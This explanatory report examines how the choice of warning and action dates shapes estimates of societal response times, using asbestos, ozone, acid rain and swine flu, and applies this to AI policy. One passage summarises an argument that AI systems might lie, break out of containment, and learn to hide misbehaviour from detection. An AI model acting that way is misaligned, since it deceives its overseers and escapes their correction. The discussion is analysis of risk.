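# Warning-to-action lead times: how the choice of dates changes the estimate, for past hazards and for AI

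## What does a warning-to-action lead time measure?

A warning-to-action lead time is the number of years between the first credible warning of a hazard and the first effective action against it. People use it as a rough gauge of how fast a society responds to danger. Most hazards have several warnings and several actions on record, so the same response can look quick or slow depending on which ones a writer picks.

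*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the EU's European Environment Agency, collects fourteen histories of hazards such as radiation, benzene and overfishing. Its introduction begins with asbestos. A British factory inspector described the injurious effects of the dust in 1898, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a gap of one hundred years. The agency asked the scientists who wrote the histories when "the first credible scientific 'early warning' of potential harm" came, and what main actions regulators and others took or failed to take, and when. The answers fix the two ends of the gap. In the closing chapter, the editors called the length of the gap the key point. They put it at many years or decades for many of the hazards, and at more than a century for some.

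The wording changed between the questions and that summary. The authors reported "main actions", whether or not they worked, and a hazard can have several. The editors measured the gap to "effective action". The starting point also changed, from a credible warning of potential harm to the identification of a specific problem, which may come later. Slides about the project's second volume, from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), refer to the first "plausible" early warning, where the 2001 volume used "credible". A plausible warning needs less evidence, so this change can move the starting date earlier and lengthen the gap.

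The fourteen histories also make a poor sample for estimating a typical speed. All of them concern agents or activities that governments once regarded as harmless and that turned out to do damage. The European Environment Agency looked for opposite cases, in which precaution proved unnecessary, and found none it considered robust enough to include. A hazard that regulators dealt with at once was also unlikely to be included. The agency disclosed that some of the chapter writers had helped to raise the alarm they were dating. Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the chemicals that caused it.

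### Lead times in arguments about AI

Writers on AI policy cite past lead times as grounds for hope and for worry, sometimes using the same hazard. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, gives a hopeful account of the ozone hole. Scientists found the hole in 1985, and "just two years later" governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals responsible. The host, Tristan Harris, hopes the story will break the feeling that an uncontrolled AI race is inevitable. His guest, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, was more guarded. She gave much of the credit to American shoppers who had turned away from spray cans in the 1970s, before anyone knew of the hole, and she expected AI companies to think mainly about the money they could make. If the story begins in the 1970s, as in her account, the gap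 is longer than two years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the same treaty as a precedent for AI but counts from the 1974 proposal that the chemicals might destroy ozone, which makes thirteen years to signature.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites climate change as a reason to doubt that warnings will lead to timely action. Carlsmith, a philosopher, discusses "warning shots", early incidents in which people notice and correct misbehaviour by a fairly weak AI system, such as lying or breaking out of a contained environment. He thinks people are too optimistic when they expect such incidents to alert the world in time if AI advances gradually. Noticing a problem does not solve it, and a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that get caught. More capable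 systems would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. Some developers would also continue even if everyone understood the danger.

Climate change is Carlsmith's main historical support for that last step. Scientists made the first greenhouse calculations in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years after that, the problem was unsolved and growing. Carlsmith concedes that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which could speed up the response. One case supports only the modest claim that a widely accepted warning can go decades without producing a solution, which is roughly what he claims.

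Others emphasize the pace of AI development. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the Montreal Protocol as a possible model for AI governance, but cautions that AI development moves faster and involves more diverse actors. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a century of technical progress compressed into ten years, while people go on thinking, negotiating and holding elections at the old speed. On that scale, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A ten-year lead time would then span a century of technical change, so a delay that earlier societies survived could do far more harm. This argument depends on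 the forecast of acceleration, however, which past lead times can't confirm.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examine what makes the gap long. Following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they describe a common playbook in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate, in which industry interests cast doubt on the science and said there was not yet enough evidence to act. They see a similar pattern in calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, and they want governments to begin with rules that force evidence into the open. Ozone, the podcast's hopeful example, is therefore an example of delay in their paper. The two readings are compatible because the podcast counts from the discovery of the hole, while the playbook covers a longer dispute.

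### The lead time and the warning margin

Write W for the year of the chosen warning and A for the year of the chosen action. The lead time is

L = A − W.

Forecasters instead use "lead time" to mean the time from a warning to the hazard, such as the two days between a flood warning and the flood, whatever people do in between. This report calls that interval the warning margin. If a warning is given in year W and the harm it warned of arrives in year H, the margin in years is M = H − W.

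The lead time alone cannot show whether a response was fast enough. Action came before the harm only if L was smaller than M, and the amount of time to spare is

M − L = (H − W) − (A − W) = H − A.

Whether an action came in time depends only on the dates of the action and the harm. People who agree on those dates can therefore agree on whether the action came in time, even if they disagree about when the first warning came. They will still disagree about how long society knew of the hazard before acting, which is a matter of responsibility more than of safety.

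The margin expected at the time of a warning can also differ from the actual one. Solomon recalled on Your Undivided Attention that the chemists who warned about ozone in 1974 expected a loss of about 5% in a hundred years. Eleven years later, scientists reported the ozone hole, with losses of around 50% over Antarctica. The treaty came thirteen years after the hypothesis, which was well within the margin the chemists expected but two years longer than the actual one.

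### Possible dates for the warning and the action

The warning date W can mark any of these events:

- First hypothesis: someone publishes the earliest statement that a specific cause could produce a specific harm.
- Scientific consensus: most relevant experts come to accept the hazard as real.
- Public salience: the hazard gets wide public and political attention.

They need not happen in that order. In Carlsmith's climate chronology, attention at the top of government came before the consensus. Choosing among them partly means choosing a level of proof, which can range from reasonable grounds for concern to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

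The action date A has more candidates:

- Voluntary step: companies or consumers change what they make or buy although no law requires it, as American shoppers did with spray cans.
- National law: one country restricts the activity within its own borders.
- Framework treaty: states recognise a problem in an international agreement without setting binding limits.
- Binding limit: a legal rule, national or international, requires a stated reduction or forbids a stated act.
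- Outcome date: the hazardous activity or the harm itself measurably falls.

One event can fill two of these places, since a national law that forbids a product is also a binding limit. Other places are years apart. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, as a stepping stone that required no direct action. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this framework treaty left the restrictions to later protocols, and the Montreal Protocol imposed them. A binding limit may also come well before a result. Scientific American's *The World Solved Acid Rain. We Can Also Solve Climate Change* says that the first agreements on ozone and acid rain set targets too modest to fix either problem, and that countries tightened them over time.

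### How far the estimate can move

Suppose a hazard has several defensible warning dates and several defensible action dates. The longest lead time anyone can report runs from the first warning to the last action, and the shortest runs from the last warning to the first action. The difference between them is the spread:

(last A − first W) − (first A − last W) = (last W − first W) + (last A − first A).

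The spread is the range of the warning dates plus the range of the action dates. Take an invented industrial solvent. A chemist publishes the hypothesis that it damages the liver in 1950, experts agree in 1962, and the newspapers take it up in 1970. The largest manufacturer withdraws it from household products in 1968, one country restricts it in 1974, a treaty sets a binding limit in 1985, and measured exposure falls in 1990. That makes twelve lead times, in years:

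| Warning date | Voluntary step, 1968 | National law, 1974 | Binding limit, 1985 | Outcome date, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis, 1950 | 18 | 24 | 35 | 40 |
| Scientific consensus, 1962 | 6 | 12 | 23 | 28 |
| Public salience, 1970 | −2 | 4 | 15 | 20 |

The lead times run from −2 to 40 years. This 42-year spread is the sum of the 20-year range of warning dates and the 22-year range of action dates. The solvent and the response to it are the same in every cell. Only a date outside one of these ranges would widen the spread. For AI, people have dated the first credible warning anywhere from 1965 to 2023, so the choice of warning date alone adds 58 years to the spread.

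The spread is an outer limit, and some cells make more sense than others. Few people would judge the response to the solvent by the years from newspaper coverage to a manufacturer's withdrawal. Still, the table shows why a comparison between hazards should use the same kind of warning date and the same kind of action date for both. Suppose a dye had a first hypothesis in 1980 and a binding limit in 1995, a lead time of 15 years. The solvent took 35 years between the same two kinds of date, so the response to the dye was 20 years quicker. But anyone who compared the dye's 15 years with the solvent's 12 years from consensus to national law would wrongly conclude that the response to the dye was slower.

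A negative lead time, such as the −2 in the table, means that the action came before the chosen warning. The European Environment Agency describes the case of John Snow, a London physician who argued in an 1849 pamphlet that contaminated water spread cholera. On 7 September 1854, during an outbreak, Snow advised the authorities to disable a water pump in Broad Street, and they removed its handle the next day. Most scientists of the time rejected Snow's theory, and Robert Koch did not announce the bacterium responsible until 1884. The lead time is five years counted from the pamphlet and one day counted from the advice. If a warning counts only once the biological cause is known, the lead time is −30 years, because the authorities acted as a precaution before there was strong proof.

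If the chosen action has not happened yet, the lead time is still running and only its minimum is known. Statisticians call such a lead time censored. Carlsmith's climate example is censored if the action is a solution to the problem. When Carlsmith wrote, the lead time was at least thirty-odd years from the consensus and at least 126 years from the calculations of 1896. The spread also has no upper end, because the last action is still in the future. Leaving censored cases out of an average makes societies look faster than they are, because the slowest responses are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating the minimum as the final figure has the same effect.

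## What makes an early warning credible?

Anyone who wants to date a warning first needs a rule for telling a warning from a guess. Five tests do most of the work:

- A named cause: someone says which substance or activity is to blame.
- A named harm: someone says what damage it does, and to whom.
- A mechanism: there is an account of how the cause could produce the harm.
- Evidence open to checking: other people can examine the cases, measurements or experiments.
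- Independent support: qualified people with no stake in the answer reach the same view.

The 1898 warning about asbestos by Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, had most of the marks of a credible warning. Gee and Greenberg quote it in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume. Deane blamed asbestos dust for injuries to the bronchial tubes and lungs, and cited cases that doctors had traced to the sufferers' work. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged, glass-like particles, which suggested how it did the damage. Deane acknowledged that convincing proof would often need reliable statistics comparing death rates, which inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect. Independent support came in 1906, when Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, told a government inquiry about a patient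 with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The same year, a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

A warning can fail some of the tests and still deserve action. John Snow had no proven mechanism for cholera when he advised disabling the Broad Street pump, but he knew that virtually all of the 83 people who had died in the area in the first days of the outbreak had drawn water from it. The European Environment Agency distinguishes knowing about a hazard from understanding the process behind it, and Snow had only the knowledge. Warnings based on theory instead lack observed cases. The chemists who warned about ozone depletion in 1974 had a mechanism but no measured damage, and I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote in 1965 about machines more intelligent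 than people, had no cases either.

Open evidence and independent support matter most when an industry holds the data. The asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers ran three in-house investigations of cancer deaths around its Rochdale factory and found no sign of lung cancer among its workers, though the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the firm asked an outside epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to investigate. Doll found that workers with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, and he published the result in 1955 although the directors tried to suppress it. The industry also held two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. Nobody outside the industry could check these reports, so their dates are a poor starting point for a public warning, but they matter for judging what the companies knew.

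Independent support for a warning does not have to come from a majority of scientists. Canada challenged the French ban on asbestos at the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body ruled in 2001 that a government may rely on qualified and respected scientists even when most of their colleagues disagree.

Epidemiologists have a longer list for the harder question of whether a statistical association reflects a cause. Austin Bradford Hill set out nine features in 1965, including a strong association, agreement between studies, harm that rises with the dose, and biological plausibility. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), David Gee argues that finding these features is good evidence of a cause, but not finding them is poor evidence of safety. Studies of a disease with many causes will often disagree, and plausibility depends on what scientists already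 know, which is least for a new hazard. The five tests should be read the same way, so a warning that fails some of them may still be right.

### Levels of proof

Evidence can be weak or strong on any of these tests, so a warning date also needs a level of proof. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) gives four levels, from a "scientific suspicion of risk" up to the "beyond all reasonable doubt" of criminal law. Gee later attached rough probabilities to them. For asbestosis, the scarring lung disease that Deane's report concerned, the table gives a plausible date for each level and the number of years from that date to the British ban of 1998.

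| Level of proof | Rough probability | Who uses it | Evidence that plausibly meets it | Years to the 1998 ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific suspicion of risk | 10–33% | Swedish regulators restricting a chemical | Deane's report, 1898 | 100 |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | 33–65% | European Commission, for precautionary measures | Dust experiments on rats, 1911 | 87 |
| Balance of evidence | 33–65% | Civil courts, as the "balance of probabilities" | An inquest and several medical reports, by 1928 | 70 |
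| Beyond all reasonable doubt | 90–99% | Criminal courts | Survey of asbestos workers, 1930 | 68 |

Matching the dates to the levels takes judgement, and the two middle dates could move by several years. The 1930 survey is the clearest match. Two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, studied 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis in a quarter of them. The rate was 66% among people with twenty or more years in the job and zero among those with less than four. The survey probably underestimated the disease, because the inspectors saw only people still at work and missed those who had left through illness.

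The percentages are loose. Gee puts statistical significance in the 90–99% band, but a significance test measures how often chance alone would produce such data if there were no effect, not the probability that the hazard is real.

How much evidence a warning needs to be credible depends on the action proposed in response. Hill thought slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little harm. Fair evidence would justify replacing a suspect oil in a workplace, but Hill wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked. By this reasoning, the same report can be credible enough to justify better ventilation but not yet a ban, so the date it became credible depends on the action being considered.

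Britain's Factory Department made inquiries about asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers risked losing premiums if the danger wasn't real, while the department risked much larger costs and a political fight. Governments also disagreed about whether asbestos caused lung cancer. The German authorities accepted that it did in 1938, and made the cancer an industrial disease eligible for compensation in 1943. Britain did not compensate for it until about 1985, thirty years after Doll's study, and then only for people who also had asbestosis.

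A single study can be reported as a warning and as a reassurance on the same day. In 2010 the Interphone study of mobile phones, which covered thirteen countries, reported suggestions of an increased risk of glioma, a brain tumour, at the highest level of exposure, but the researchers added that biases and errors prevented a causal interpretation. According to the European Environment Agency, the BBC reported that there was no proof of a cancer risk, while The Telegraph reported that half an hour of use a day increased the risk. Someone who later dates the first warning about mobile phones could count the study as either a warning or a reassurance.

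Requiring strong proof also delays the warning date when a disease is slow to appear. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to develop, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years on average. Irving Selikoff, an American doctor who studied insulation workers, could show a clear excess of lung cancer only after 25 years of follow-up. By the time such results arrived, factories had usually reduced the dust, and their owners could say that the old figures no longer applied. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". If a warning counts only once such studies are complete, its date will fall decades after people first breathed the dust, and the lead time will look short because it leaves out those decades.

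Scientific convention has the same effect. Researchers usually accept a finding only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. This guards against false positives, which are claims of an effect that isn't there, but leaves more room for false negatives, in which a real effect goes unnoticed. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, Shrader-Frechette accepts that priority for pure science, where a false claim is the main danger, but distinguishes pure science from research that affects people's welfare, where missing a harm can lead to deaths.

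### Asbestos in 1898, 1930 and 1965

The European Environment Agency's volume gives two starting dates for asbestos, 67 years apart. In the preface, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, the agency's director in 2001, dates the "first clear and credible early warning" to 1898, and the body of the volume uses the same date. The conclusions count the harm as a "known" risk only from 1965. Measured to the ban of 1998, the lead time is 100 years from the earlier date and 33 from the later one.

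The editors chose the later date because they class mesothelioma as a matter of "ignorance" before 1959, meaning a harm that nobody had thought of. They use "uncertainty" for possible harms that people know about but cannot put a probability on, and "risk" for harms whose nature and probability are both known. So Jiménez Beltrán and the editors were applying different levels of proof, and the 1898 warning needs to meet only the lower one.

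They were also dating different harms. The 1965 entry combines respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma, so the disease that took longest to establish sets the date for all three. Deane wrote about injured lungs. The first report of cancer in Gee and Greenberg's history is from 1932, when a freelance investigator told the Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis patients who also had cancer. Doctors saw mesotheliomas in connection with asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s, but the link became clear through cases in South Africa. In 1955 a local doctor noticed several cases of this normally rare cancer near the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients and found that all but two had earlier been exposed to asbestos, some of them by playing on waste dumps as children. They published in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted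 that asbestos was the cause.

Gee revised the table for the agency's second volume in 2013 and moved the start of the "known" risk from asbestos back 35 years, to 1930. The date for mesothelioma stayed at 1959. Since 1930 is the year of the Merewether and Price survey, the new date seems to follow asbestosis instead of the cancers. The history was the same in both versions, but the writer accepted different evidence as enough. In the next row, the start of the uncertainty about antibiotics in animal feed moved from 1969 to 1965.

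Whether a warning about one harm counts as a warning about another is disputed. Anyone who measures the response to mesothelioma from 1898 blames governments for ignoring a cancer that nobody had yet linked to asbestos. But less dust would have meant fewer cancers whatever the reason for removing it, and Gee and Greenberg argue that early action against asbestosis would at least have reduced the later "surprises". The protection would have been incomplete, because a few months of exposure seemed enough to cause mesothelioma, while asbestosis usually took ten years or more. The 1898 date is therefore fair for asking why factories stayed dusty, but the question of why governments did not ban a substance that caused mesothelioma should be dated from around 1960.

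### Why the first warning keeps getting earlier

The first warning about a hazard is the earliest one that historians have found so far, so a new find can only make that date earlier. Dates for scientific consensus can move either way when someone re-examines the record. The lead time from the first warning therefore tends to grow as research goes on, although the response itself hasn't changed. A hazard that many historians have studied will also seem to have had a slower response than one that few have studied, because more people have searched its archives. Jiménez Beltrán allowed for this in his preface when he dated the warning about ozone-damaging chemicals to 1974, "though some may argue that important clues were missed earlier".

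Hindsight also makes old remarks look clearer than they were, as with the 1911 entry in the asbestos record. Merewether used the phrase "reasonable grounds for suspicion" in 1933, looking back on the rat experiments after the survey had settled the matter. At the time of the experiments, the Factory Department pressed for better ventilation and then found too little evidence to go further.

Murray's evidence in 1906 can also be read in two ways. Murray passed on a patient's account of nine dead workmates, but told the inquiry that employers now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down, so the disease was less likely to occur than before. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Modern readers notice the nine deaths, but the committee had one patient's unconfirmed story and an expert's reassurance. It is fairer to fault the committee for not sending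 someone to check the story than for ignoring proof. The European Environment Agency asked for conclusions that reflected "the spirit of the times" and not hindsight, but writers who already know the ending will find that hard.

Historians of science have met the same difficulty with discoveries. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn discussed it in "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery" (*Science*, June 1962) and *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), using oxygen as one example. Joseph Priestley produced the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775, after more tests, he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists of the day believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, who began work after Priestley's experiments, understood the gas better and came to see it as a distinct gas by about 1777.

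Kuhn argues that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is, which takes time and often several people. Oxygen was therefore not discovered at a single moment. Kuhn could still narrow the dates, because nobody had discovered it before 1774 and somebody had by 1777 or soon after.

Hazards, like the scientific discoveries Kuhn describes, often become known gradually. Deane recognised in 1898 that asbestos dust did harm, but it took until 1930 to measure the disease and until the 1960s to establish the full range of harms. Following Kuhn, one would give a range for each disease, such as 1898 to 1930 for asbestosis and 1959 to 1964 for mesothelioma, and calculate the shortest and longest lead times from it. Warnings differ from discoveries, however, because a warning is a document with an author and a date. The date of Deane's report is known, so the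 uncertainty is about when people knew enough for the report to count as a credible warning.

Other historians objected to the search for forerunners itself. The French historian of science Hélène Metzger attacked the notion of the "precursor" in a 1939 lecture, available in English in *Hélène Metzger on Precursors* (2021). The philosopher Georges Canguilhem later called the habit the "virus of the precursor", which Moro Abadía (2009) describes as the tendency to look in the past for the forerunners of modern scientific thinking. Someone with this habit takes a passage out of its period and gives it a meaning that only later events supply. In the same way, an obscure sentence about a chemical can be misread as a warning because the chemical later turned out to be dangerous.

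Some early dates are still usable despite this criticism. Deane's text names the dust and the injury plainly enough to be understood without later science. It also appeared in the annual reports of the Chief Inspector of Factories, which circulated widely among politicians and policy-makers. The European Environment Agency distinguishes "institutional ignorance", when somebody in society has the information but the decision-makers do not, from "societal ignorance", when nobody has it. An early statement provides a sound warning date if a reader in that year would have understood which cause and which harm it meant. If the question is how fast governments reacted, the statement must also have reached someone who could act.

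### Warnings that proved wrong

Deane listed asbestos as one of four dusty occupations that inspectors had under observation in 1898. To judge how much weight such a report deserved, a minister would have needed to know how often reports of that kind proved right. If T of the warnings that met a given level of proof turned out to be true and F turned out to be false, the share that proved right is T / (T + F). A collection of disasters includes only the true warnings, so it cannot give this share, however many cases it contains. Historians who count only those warnings are judging credibility by the outcome.

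That limits what the agency's histories can show, because it chose cases that had gone badly. The second volume covered a wider range of topics, including climate change, but the European Environment Agency conceded that most of its cases were also false negatives. Only five of the 34 cases across both volumes describe precautionary action. The editors took advice on topics from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health that Selikoff had helped to found. Readers therefore cannot infer from the collection that a new warning is probably true, although this selection does not make the dates wrong. The same kind of selection affects datasets that measure delays across many hazards.

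The agency tried to fill the gap in 2013 with a chapter on false alarms. It draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), in which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity did not pose the risk. For each case they looked first at reviews by international panels, then at national ones, then at journals.

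In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner found four false positives among 88 alleged cases: the American decision in 1971 to plant extra maize against a leaf blight that did not return, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, and American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food. About a third of the cases were real risks, such as acid rain. For another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still too uncertain to decide. The rest were mostly alarms that no regulator had acted on, complaints that looked at only one part of a risk, and measures that reduced one danger while creating another. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution.

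In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply in the same journal as the original study, Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the question but rejected the method. He argued that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstration of harm. For example, he said, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would be another reason the study found so few false alarms.

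Part of this objection holds even if the team classified every case correctly. Showing that something is harmless is very hard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for agents that probably do not cause cancer. Classifying a case as a false alarm therefore requires much stronger proof than accepting a warning like Deane's. If all of the roughly 29 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the false positives would rise from 4 of the 88 cases to about 33, or from 5% to nearly 40%. The 88 cases are also not a representative sample of warnings, because most came from a few books and articles by people who thought regulation excessive. The result is therefore good evidence that these critics had few proven examples, but weak evidence about how often warnings are wrong.

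The definition also leaves out the false alarms that matter most for dating warnings. In 1998 the medical journal The Lancet published a study of twelve children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The study named a cause and a harm, and other researchers could check the claim. Large studies then found no association, and in 2004 ten of the paper's authors withdrew support for its findings. Hansen and Tickner classify the case as an "unregulated alarm" because no health agency restricted the vaccine. That is sensible in a study of regulation, but in a study of warnings the case is a false alarm. Testing for independent support exposed it, which took several years.

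### What people can judge at the time

The 1976 swine flu scare shows that a strong warning can still be wrong. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, which killed 40 to 50 million people. A major epidemic had followed every previous appearance of a new strain, and some researchers thought that epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. Most of the government's expert advisers wanted to produce vaccine for the whole population at once. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and some people died as a result of the programme.

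Officials in 1976 could apply all five tests. They could also compare the costs of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act. The vaccine would cost $135 million, while the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. On those figures the programme was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 2% to 3.5%, assuming that the vaccine prevented all the losses and did no harm. The vaccine did turn out to cause harm. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have required less evidence for manufacturing than for injecting 200 million people. Others thought distribution would take too long, and the committee never openly discussed the idea.

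After the Fort Dix outbreak, officials could not know whether an epidemic would come. It also becomes clear only later whether the proposed mechanism was right, what further harms the same cause would produce, and whether someone had given the same warning years before. A warning date that depends on any of these uses information that nobody had at the time. A warning can instead be dated to the earliest year in which a reader with only that year's knowledge could have found a stated cause, a stated harm, and evidence at a stated level of proof. Deane's report of 1898 qualifies at the level of suspicion. The Fort Dix outbreak also qualifies, as does the Lancet paper at a low enough level, so a fair count of how societies respond to credible warnings has to include both.

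## What makes an action effective?

The action at the end of a lead time is as hard to date as the warning at its start, because "effective" has at least three meanings. An action is formally effective when governments have signed it or it has legal force, behaviourally effective when the hazardous activity falls, and counterfactually effective when the activity is lower than it would have been without the action. An action can be effective in any one of these senses without the others, and each sense gives a different date.

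Researchers who study treaties have not settled on one definition of effectiveness. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, some judge a treaty by whether it solved the problem that led to it, while others look at its outputs, outcomes and impacts. Byrne (2015) accepts in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* that no definitive approach exists.

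The formal standard can be applied using documents alone, but a treaty has several formal dates. Governments adopt a text, then sign and ratify it one by one, and it enters into force once enough of them have ratified it. These steps can be years apart. In December 2012, governments adopted the Doha Amendment, which set a second round of greenhouse gas targets under the Kyoto Protocol for 2013 to 2020. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*).

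The behavioural standard needs a consistent series of measurements that begins before the action. For European air pollution, the official emission figures go back only to 1980, the baseline year of the first sulphur treaty, so they cannot show whether emissions were already falling in the 1970s.

The counterfactual standard needs an estimate of what would have happened without the action, which nobody can observe. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, describes the main obstacles. Countries choose whether to join a treaty, and those whose pollution is already falling may be more willing to sign. A treaty can also change what happens in countries that stay out, because cleaner technology spreads to them or polluting industries move there. Governments may also cut pollution before a treaty has legal force, in anticipation of it. These early cuts are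 the main reason this standard is the hardest to assign a date to, because researchers have to decide when the action began to matter before they can estimate whether it did.

### Acid rain and the Helsinki Protocol

Sulphur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and oil. It turns into acid in the atmosphere, and the wind can carry it thousands of kilometres before it falls on lakes and forests. By Isaksen's account, observers first noted the damage in the early 1920s, but the idea that the pollution came from far away got little attention until the 1960s, when scientists began to link sulphur from continental Europe to the acidification of Scandinavian lakes. Several governments doubted the link, but studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed it and produced a broader scientific consensus. The 1960s are a better date for the first hypothesis because the observers in the 1920s had identified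 the damage but not its distant cause.

In November 1979, European and North American governments agreed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. Its parties promised to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent air pollution". It was a framework treaty, with no figures for reductions, and entered into force in March 1983. The Helsinki Protocol set the first binding limit on emissions. It opened for signature in July 1985 and entered into force in September 1987. Countries that ratified it had to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993.

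*EUROPE*, edie's trade-press report on one of the convention's four-yearly reviews, gives sulphur emissions in Austria, Finland and Sweden as less than a fifth of their 1980 level. Canada's had fallen by 45% and Bulgaria's by 30%. All five countries had ratified the protocol and cut emissions by at least the required 30%. Bulgaria's record is the hardest to interpret. Isaksen left it out of the analysis, along with Poland, Germany and the former Soviet states, because the upheaval in Eastern Europe changed emissions there for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

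These records satisfy the behavioural standard, but they do not show that the protocol caused the cuts. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) tested this in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, using data from 19 European countries for 1980 to 1994 to compare those that ratified with those that did not. Their regression models allowed for lasting differences between countries, and they took particular care to account for countries choosing whether to ratify. Ratifiers cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had "no discernible effect", which suggests that these countries would have made the cuts anyway.

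Other researchers have reached different answers, sometimes from similar data. In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (2007), Aakvik and Tjøtta studied 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in emissions in countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol with the change in other countries over the same years. They also randomly assigned 1,000 invented protocols to countries to see how large an effect chance alone would produce. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol cut emissions by about 3% a year, but the effect was no longer significant in their 2011 version, which controlled for linear and quadratic trends in each country.

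Isaksen reran the 2011 analysis and traced the missing effect mainly to those trend controls. If a treaty makes emissions fall steadily faster, a model that gives each country its own trend line can include the treaty's effect in that trend.

Isaksen's own method was the synthetic control, which builds a comparison country out of several real ones. For each ratifier, Isaksen chose weights for countries that had not ratified, so that their weighted average matched the ratifier's emissions per head before 1980 and, as far as possible, its income and its use of fossil fuels. The estimated effect in year t is

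effect = Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ),

where Y is the ratifier's emissions in that year, Y₁ to Yₙ are the emissions of the other countries, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one. All emissions are on a scale where 100 is the level in the year before the treatment begins. "Synthetic France", for example, shows what French emissions might have done if France had stayed out.

By 1993, ratifiers' emissions were 49% below their starting level, while the synthetic countries' were 27% below. The protocol's estimated effect is the difference, 22 percentage points, or a little under half of the total cut. By this estimate, the ratifiers would have come within three points of their promised 30% cut without the protocol, so meeting the target is poor evidence that the protocol changed what they did.

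The estimate is uncertain. The average effect over the whole period from 1980 to 1994 was 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 24%. Every ratifier except Canada came out below its synthetic counterpart, but no single country's result was statistically significant. The pooled result was significant at the 1% level, but only at the 10% level in a test that allowed for neighbouring countries moving together.

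The timing is the largest problem. Isaksen counted the treatment from 1980, the year after the convention. The gap between ratifiers and synthetic countries reached 23% by 1985 and was 22% after ten years. But the Helsinki Protocol opened for signature only in July 1985. When Isaksen counted from 1987, the year the protocol came into force, the effect was small and no longer significant.

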